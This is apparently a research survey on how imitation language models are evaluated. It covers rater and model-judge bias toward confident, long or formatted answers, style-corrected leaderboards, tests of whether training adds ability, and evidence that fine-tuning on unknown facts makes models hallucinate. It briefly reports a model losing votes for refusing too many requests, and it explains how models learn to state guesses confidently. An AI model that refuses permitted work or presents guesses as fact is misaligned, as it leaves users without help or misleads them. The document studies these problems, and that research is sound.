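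### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much tone affects the errors people notice. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

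| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, and the workers found the fewest in them. The workers found over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their own checks, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, but neither problem easily explains this drop.

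The workers were supposed to check both answers in each pair for seven kinds of error, looking facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 a pair and a median of just over £13 an hour across the study, which suggests that they spent about three minutes on each pair.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason raters misjudge answers. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer the same model had written for a different prompt, and the workers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though an answer to a different prompt can still be accurate. The researchers suspected that workers' first impression of an answer affected how they judged everything else about it.

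This helps explain the Berkeley ratings, because ChatGPT's authoritative tone was among the first things the student models learned. Suppose a student model makes a factual error in 40% of its answers and ChatGPT in 10%. Raters who catch only 9% of errors in confident answers will find errors in about 4% of the student's answers and 1% of ChatGPT's, so the two models will look almost equally reliable.

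### Long wrong answers and short correct ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) varied the length and accuracy of answers separately. It used 40 of the 80 questions from Vicuna's original evaluation, leaving out mathematics, coding and other questions that were hard to judge fairly. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each question, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some versions were correct and others had factual or language errors, and each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50.

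The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude 1. The study calls the 20 graduates experts, but it chose them for their command of English, not for knowledge of the subjects. Each group's choices produced Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. The table converts the published ratings into the expected score of the correct answer, with a tie counting as half a win:

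| Comparison | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct against long with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Short and correct against long with major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Short and correct against long with several minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |

When answers were equally long, crowd workers barely favoured correct ones over ones with major errors, and they preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. The experts and both models did much better, but the errors were easy to spot, and an imitation model's mistakes are usually harder to see. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, for stress.

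When the errors were minor, both models preferred the long answer to the short correct one. GPT-4 sometimes chose a long answer even when it pointed out errors in that answer in its written explanation, so it could detect the mistakes but gave them too little weight.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, the short correct answer's expected score against the long one with minor errors rose from 35% to 72%. When crowd workers did, it stayed at about 40%. A more specific question helps only judges that can recognise the errors and that check for them.

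Vicuna's developers reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 80% of the time. Wu and Aji point out that this figure excludes ties and inconsistent verdicts, and that agreement is about 60% when those are included. In Wu and Aji's own study, GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed on individual comparisons only slightly more often than they would by chance. Two kinds of judge can therefore both prefer longer answers overall while disagreeing about most individual pairs.

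### What model judges penalise

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, ran a similar test on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. In each run, they altered every answer from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in a single way and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered Llama's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

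A small penalty for one wrong fact is partly defensible, since most of each altered answer was still correct. A penalty almost five times as large for brevity is harder to defend, because the model that shortened the answers had instructions to keep every factual claim.

The group also asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score style, correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and overall quality. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score and 0.88 with the correctness score. These correlations alone don't prove that the judges ignored correctness, since better models tend to do well on both style and correctness, but they fit the results of the rewriting experiment.

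Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight strong models. The rankings from Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, correlated at 0.81. Their correlations with LiveBench, a benchmark with definite correct answers, were 0.51 and 0.65 respectively. The sample is small, but the Berkeley group had seen a similar pattern, with people and model judges agreeing more closely with each other than with tests of capability.

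### Separating style from the vote

Several leaderboards now try to correct for these preferences statistically. Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and predicts the probability that A beats B from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

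Fitting this formula to the votes credits the whole of A's success to A's strength, even if voters were responding to the length of its answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a version with additional terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

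Here $f_{k,A}$ is the count of style feature $k$ in A's answer, and the four features are tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Each coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly a feature affects votes across all the models. The strengths $\beta$ then rank the models with style held equal.

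In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always longer by an amount that normalises to $z = 1$. To simplify, suppose they don't differ in headings, lists or bold text. Without style terms, A's lead is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249, so with length included the lead is 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156. The formula then gives these predictions:

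| A's answer compared with B's | A's predicted share of votes |
|---|---|
| Longer ($z = 1$) | 60% |
| Same length ($z = 0$) | 54% |
| Shorter ($z = -1$) | 48% |

A is still slightly stronger, but its Elo lead shrinks from about 70 points to 27. This correction could not have come from the votes between A and B alone, because A's answers were always longer by the same amount. The estimate of 0.249 requires votes where the difference in length varies.

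On real votes, length had by far the largest effect. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. A length advantage of $z = 1$ raises a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. This effect is modest, but many models were so close together that it changed their rankings considerably. Controlling for all four features lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

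*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model judge's preferences change with the verbosity of answers. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The model had the same knowledge each time, so the 41-point difference came from one line in the prompt.

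Their correction predicts the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x\right)$$

The first term compares the models' overall strengths. In the second, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and tanh reduces the effect of extra length once the difference is large. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $d_x$, which affects some models more than others. After fitting the formula, the group set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers then scored 41.9% and its detailed ones 51.6%, a difference of about 10 points.

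The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues used the Arena as their standard but acknowledged that its voters may also focus on surface features. The closer match therefore shows that the judge became better at predicting votes, but not necessarily at recognising correct answers.

### What the corrections leave out

Both methods work only on features that someone has thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the Arena's correction that also accounts for emoji and positive or negative sentiment. That version does not account for how confident an answer sounds, which hid errors in Hosking's experiment.

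Votes can also depend on things that are neither style nor knowledge. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed the model's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. Counting headings and tokens doesn't show whether a voter disliked an answer because it was a refusal or for some other reason.

Controlling for length can also correct too much. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A regression on past votes can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness, so holding length equal may remove credit for correct answers. LMSYS therefore planned randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

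### Newer judges

Most of these experiments used judges from 2023 and 2024. More recent models know more and should catch more factual errors, but they may still give those errors too little weight. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests model judges on scientific research ideas by rewriting each idea in different styles without changing its content. It finds that style still biases their evaluations, and proposes adding a module that identifies features of the writing and guides the judge to discount them.

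Research ideas are especially hard to judge because nobody can look up whether an untested idea is good. The result is therefore better evidence that style still influences model judges than that they still overlook false statements. For factual answers, Wu and Aji's finding that a capable judge does better when asked only about accuracy is probably more useful. For human raters, Gudibande and colleagues recommended using people who know the subject and writing harder prompts that expose differences between models.

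### When a preference for style is reasonable

A preference for style can be reasonable. Headings make a long answer easier to use, and a detailed answer may save the reader from asking again. LMSYS writes that for its own voters, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't correct for length because people, like its model judge, preferred longer answers. Wu and Aji's short answers had about half as many words as the long ones, so a reader might reasonably have accepted a few wrong details in exchange for more advice.

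When Hosking's group told models to sound uncertain, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. A model that answers confidently is more useful than one that won't answer, provided it is usually right.

This defence applies when people are asked which answer they prefer, but not when they are asked whether an answer is true. Hosking's workers marked fewer factual errors in authoritative answers, which actually contained more, and that is a mistake whichever style they preferred. The Berkeley workers judged overall quality, so a vote for the student could reflect a reasonable preference, a missed error or both.

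Part of the students' improvement in those ratings was useful, because untuned LLaMA often ignored instructions and the students stayed on task. For someone who wants help drafting a friendly email and can check the details, staying on task may matter more than a score on Natural Questions. But someone asking about an unfamiliar subject can't correct the errors, so a confident wrong answer may be worse for them than an awkward one that gives some reason to doubt it.

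## How to measure what the base model already contains

A test with right and wrong answers avoids rater bias. But a higher score does not show whether the imitation model learned something new or whether its base model could already solve the problems but rarely did.

Researchers disagree about what the base model already contains partly because "already there" can mean several things, and a model can meet one standard and fail another. A capability might count as already there if a handful of examples brings it out, if a change to the model's last layer brings it out, if the base model gets the answer right once in a few hundred attempts, or if fine-tuning has to add very little information.

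### How soon performance levels off

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a small set of fine-tuning examples should be enough, and the evidence for it in the LIMA paper was mainly people's preferences. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the prediction on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, starting at 100, and tested them without solved examples in the prompt.

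Scores kept rising as the data grew. The group fitted a power law, in which $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

The exponent $1/b$ determines how much extra data helps. These are the exponents for the smallest model in each family:

| Task and test | Examples available | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
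| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.183 |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 2,700 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.106 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.141 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), Conifer data | 5,000 | 0.084 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), Dolly data | 15,000 | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.069 |

The curve fitted to Llama-3-8B's GSM8K scores has an exponent of 0.131, so ten times as much data multiplies the score by 1.35. The fitted score is about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. The same model's coding curve is much flatter, rising only from 33% to 40% between 100 and 10,000 examples. The case against early saturation is therefore strong for mathematics but fairly weak for coding, at least with the better base model.

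The group then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. On mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the reduction in formatting errors came from the first 100 training examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall with more data. In a separate comparison, the group fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. A developer who relied on that judge would have concluded that 1,000 general examples were enough.

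Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Their results refute the idea that a few examples always exhaust what fine-tuning can do, but the power law describes only the range they tested, since the mathematics curve for Llama-3-8B would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. They also repeated the test on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, to check that contamination did not explain the mathematics results, and found much the same trend.

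But a slow rise in scores as training data grows does not show that the ability is new. A base model may know how to do every step of a word problem and still need thousands of examples before it does them reliably. Larger models gained more points from the same data, but as with LIMO's weaker and stronger bases, this could happen whether training elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one.

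### What a change to the output layer can do

A language model's last step is simple compared with everything before it. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and the output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this to separate shallow changes from deep ones. They kept all the earlier layers of a base model fixed and trained only an adjustment $\Delta W$, so that the scores became

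$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained the adjustment to match the token probabilities of the tuned version of the same model. The adjustment could change which words the base model chose, but not how it processed the text. They call what the adjustment can still reproduce under this restriction "superficial knowledge".

The base models were Llama-2-7B and 13B, and the tuned models were Meta's own chat versions. On prompts that invite toxic or dangerous answers, the adjusted base models scored exactly as well as the tuned ones. On GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative, a gap remained:

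| Model and test | Base | Output layer adjusted | Fully tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| 13B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |

In one GSM8K problem, Toula buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The adjusted model began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The tuned model did the same multiplications and got the right total, $694. A change in wording was enough to make the base model work through the problem in steps, which it could evidently do already, but it did not fix the addition.

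Similarly, the base and tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the adjustment removed nearly all of that difference. Some of the difference later in the answer remained. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment also changes how a model reasons and uses context.

But the base scores on GSM8K are suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues measured 14.5 for the original LLaMA-13B, more than twice what Chen's group got from its successor, so the prompt probably lowered the base models' scores. A better prompt would have narrowed the overall gap, perhaps mostly by shrinking the part that the output layer can close.

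The definition is also open to question, because the output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, so a change confined to it can still be large. A change in an earlier layer might only switch on a method of adding numbers that the model learned in pretraining. The experiment locates the change within the network, which helps distinguish style from other changes, but it does not establish that those other changes added anything new.

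### What the base model can do in many attempts

Another approach is to leave the base model unchanged and let it try each problem many times. Researchers use a score called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. They sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If a model answers a problem 100 times and is right twice, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@10 is about 19%. For 50 attempts, the fraction is $(50 \times 49)/(100 \times 99)$, or about 0.25, so pass@50 is about 75%. An ordinary benchmark would show the model almost always failing a problem that it can solve.

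If training only makes good answers more frequent, the trained model should do better with one attempt, but the base model should catch up as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

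| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Models trained with six different algorithms solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of problems within 256 attempts, about the same as the base model. Similar patterns appeared with other models and in coding and visual problems. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems given many attempts, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

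Distillation gave a different result. When Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student of R1 against its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student's curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. They concluded that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns from the teacher that its base lacked. The difference makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model happens to write, whereas a teacher's text can contain steps the student would almost never have produced.

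This is the most direct evidence so far that training on a stronger model's text adds ability, but it comes from one student with an open-weight teacher. Giving both models the same number of attempts may also have favored the student. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on R1's text wrote about 13 times as much per problem as its base model. If the same was true here, the student had far more room to check and correct its work in each attempt. A fair test would also compare the two models at equal numbers of tokens.

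### Lucky guesses and the replies to Yue

A large $k$ also gives more chances to be right by accident. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such questions had at least one correct chain of reasoning. On AIME 2024, after they removed questions that the model could guess, five of six did, not counting one unclear case. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in coding, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

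Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) see guessing as a bigger problem than Yue's group did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024.

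Because there were so many attempts to check, an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers verified a sample by hand. Model judges often give tidy answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning may make reasoning tidier as well as more correct, so the judge may have scored the trained model somewhat too high.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof of why rewarding final answers should improve reasoning. The training algorithm samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. With $\sigma$ for the spread of rewards in a large group, the average push towards an attempt with correct reasoning is

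$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

and for faulty reasoning it is $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. Suppose that 20% of attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%. The push is then about +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning. Training favours sound reasoning even though it never checks the reasoning itself.

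The proof is weaker evidence of new ability than it may seem. It explains how correct reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some, which Yue's group would also expect. If $p$ is zero on a problem, there is no correct reasoning to reward. The model could still improve on that problem by training on others, but the proof does not cover this.

Another reply, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes to the developers of ProRL, is that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL with the model it started from and has examples for both sides. One task is to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. With 15 points, the starting model succeeded in 10% of single attempts and ProRL in all of them, but the starting model reached 100%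 by 512 attempts. With 20 points, the starting model solved none in one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% in one and 98% in two. On other tasks, training narrowed what the model could solve.

The survey suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how hard the task is for the base model. It makes the model succeed more often on tasks the base model already solves sometimes, and it may lead to new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the base model's ability. The question remained open in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

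These replies are about reinforcement learning, and they do not weaken the claim that distillation widens what a model can solve. They do show that the conclusion depends on the task and on how strictly one grades the reasoning. It also depends on $k$, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so "the base model can do it" is meaningful only for a number of attempts that someone could actually run.

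### How much information the model needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure what is missing from the base model in bits. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

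The model's weights don't count toward the program's length, but everything else does, such as a prompt, training examples or new weights. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that the model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the group built many programs and recorded how long each was and how well it did. Some put examples into the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on examples, and others added trained weights. The programs used the model's own predictions to compress text, so more predictable text takes fewer bits. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

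The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion. Before adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The Python script takes up at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves less than 200 bytes for the compressed task text. The examples came from MetaMath, an extended version of GSM8K's training set. No matter who writes such examples, so little text cannot contain the English, arithmetic and planning needed for over a thousand different problems, so nearly all of that must have been in the base model already.

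Reaching the highest scores took much larger programs. SmolLM3 stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about 6.2 GB, roughly the size of all the model's weights, so the program was in effect a complete retrained copy of the model.

The 6.2 GB is almost certainly far more than the task requires. The group estimates its whole GSM8K training set at about 30 million bits, or under 4 MB. A program that stored this data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The method's main limitation is that every figure is an upper bound. It shows that a program of that length is enough, but a much shorter one may exist.

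With this definition, Vergara-Browne's group can answer Raghavendra's. Performance can keep rising with more data even if the base model contains most of what the task needs, because the last few points may take far more information than the rest. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly did better. The two groups therefore disagree less about the results than about what the hypothesis means. It is false if it means that a few examples give the best possible score, but it holds for this model on this test if it means only that they can give a good one.

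The group also disputes Chen's use of the output layer. When it trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K, the program was long and the score was low, while other methods achieved higher scores with shorter programs. The limits of training only the output layer are therefore a poor guide to how much information the base model is missing.

The required length fell sharply after the developers' own post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the post-trained models anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing ability easier to reach. But SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so its post-training did more than make the old best score easier to reach. Both models' post-training had included data related to GSM8K and to IFEval, the other test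 used, and the group acknowledges that this may explain part of the effect.

A low bit count can also mislead, because new knowledge can be short. Teaching a model that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma might take only a few dozen bits, even if the fact is entirely new to it. A short program is good evidence of elicitation only when the task requires far more information than the program could hold. The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling on what a student model could have learned from its teacher. If we assume for illustration that the base model needs two bits per token, LIMA's training data holds about 190 KB of information, the largest ChatGPT set from Berkeley 38 MB, and the o3-mini responses used to train phi-4-reasoning about 2 GB. The last figure leaves far more room for real transfer, though it does not show that any took place.

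### What each position has to show

The claim that imitation copies only style requires evidence that the student solves no more problems than its base, after allowing for format and giving both the same number of attempts. Chen's method would be a good second test. It requires the tuned model's full token probabilities, which are available for a student built on an open base but not for a proprietary teacher. If imitation had changed only style, adjusting the base model's output layer should reproduce nearly all of the student's behaviour.

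If the base model catches up with the student within a realistic number of attempts, or a short program matches the student on a broad task, that would support the view that imitation brings out existing ability. Early saturation would also support this view, but late saturation is only weak evidence against it.

The claim that a teacher adds capability is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the base model lacked that capability. After a thousand failed attempts, the next could still succeed, and a short program could exist even if a search failed to find it. The best available evidence is a student that stays ahead of its base model at large $k$ with reasoning that holds up when checked. In Yue's comparison, a student of R1 keeps its lead at large $k$, but the published checks of the reasoning covered base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, not the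 distilled model.

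## Whether fine-tuning on a teacher's answers adds factual knowledge

Facts are a simpler test than reasoning of whether a teacher adds anything to a student. A model can sometimes work out the answer to a mathematics problem it has never seen, but it cannot work out where an obscure singer was born. Several researchers have argued that training a student on facts it lacks is risky because it teaches the student to hallucinate, which means presenting false statements as true.

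### How copying answers could teach a student to guess

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described the problem before ChatGPT existed. Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce an expert's demonstrations, and imitating a proprietary model is one form of it. The trouble starts when the expert has information that the model lacks. If $h$ is the missing information and $x$ is what the expert writes, the model's best imitation is

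$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a plausible value of $h$ at random and then writing what an expert who had confirmed it would write, so the model's guesses sound as confident as an expert's statements of fact.

John Schulman of OpenAI applied the idea to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, an example with the answer "Sci-Fi" trains the model to look facts up. If it doesn't contain the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with the answer "Solo" trains the model to answer without having anything to look up. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out the argument, which for an imitation model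 runs as follows:

1. The teacher answers a question from its own knowledge.
2. The student trains to give the same answer, and the developer doesn't know whether the student's base model has the fact.
3. If it does, the training reinforces recall.
4. If it doesn't, the student may memorise that one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn something more general, which is to name a plausible answer whether or not it has one.
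5. When a user asks about another fact the student lacks, it invents an answer.

Suppose a teacher model has learned the birthplaces of 100 singers and the student model has learned only 50 of them. The teacher's answers always name a town. When the student hasn't learned a singer's birthplace, it might give "I don't know" a probability of 90% and the right town 1%, for a loss of 4.6. Spreading its probability evenly over ten likely towns, one of them right, would reduce the loss to 2.3, so training pushes it to guess. If the student were then asked about 100 new singers and had already learned half of their birthplaces, it would get 50 right from memory and about 5 by luck. It would get about 45 wrong, in the same confident tone.

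Goldberg noted that the mismatch can also teach a student to decline questions it could have answered, because the teacher declined them. He and Schulman favoured reinforcement learning as a remedy, since it can penalise wrong answers more heavily than admissions of ignorance. Schulman thought that models could often tell whether they knew the answer to a simple question, which would give them a basis for admitting ignorance.

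Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination more than reinforcement learning had in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. But those tests used tasks such as summarising a passage, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory. The second was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might store the new fact, as pretraining does, which has to be tested by experiment.

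### Sorting facts into known and unknown

The most careful experiment is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). It used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The answers came from Wikidata rather than a teacher model, but this doesn't affect the argument.

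The group first had to establish what the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind of question. With each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, or 170 answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | Correct answers from the base model | Share of facts |
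|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer correct with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Correct only in some of the random samples | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% |

For example, the capital of Toledo District in Belize was "maybe known" because the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital.

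"Unknown" here means the model failed 170 times, which doesn't prove the fact was absent. But the label was fairly reliable, since after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, changing only the proportion of unknown facts. They removed any overlap in people, places and answers between training and test questions, so a model could not pass the test by memorising its training data.

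### What happened as the model learned new facts

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the data hardly changed the score. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, and its test score had fallen in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

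The effect is clearest in models trained on a single category:

| Facts in the training data | Test score at its peak | Test score after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
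| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that its base version had gotten right with every prompt. Long training alone can't explain this loss, because 50 passes on highly known facts caused almost none.

The group also fitted a simple formula to the scores after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

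Here $N$ is the number of training facts of each kind that the model has learned and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If the model doesn't know half the facts in the set before training, learning all of that half should lower its score by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured score of a model trained on such a set fell from a peak of 43.0 to 38.8 after 50 passes, also a drop of 4.2 points.

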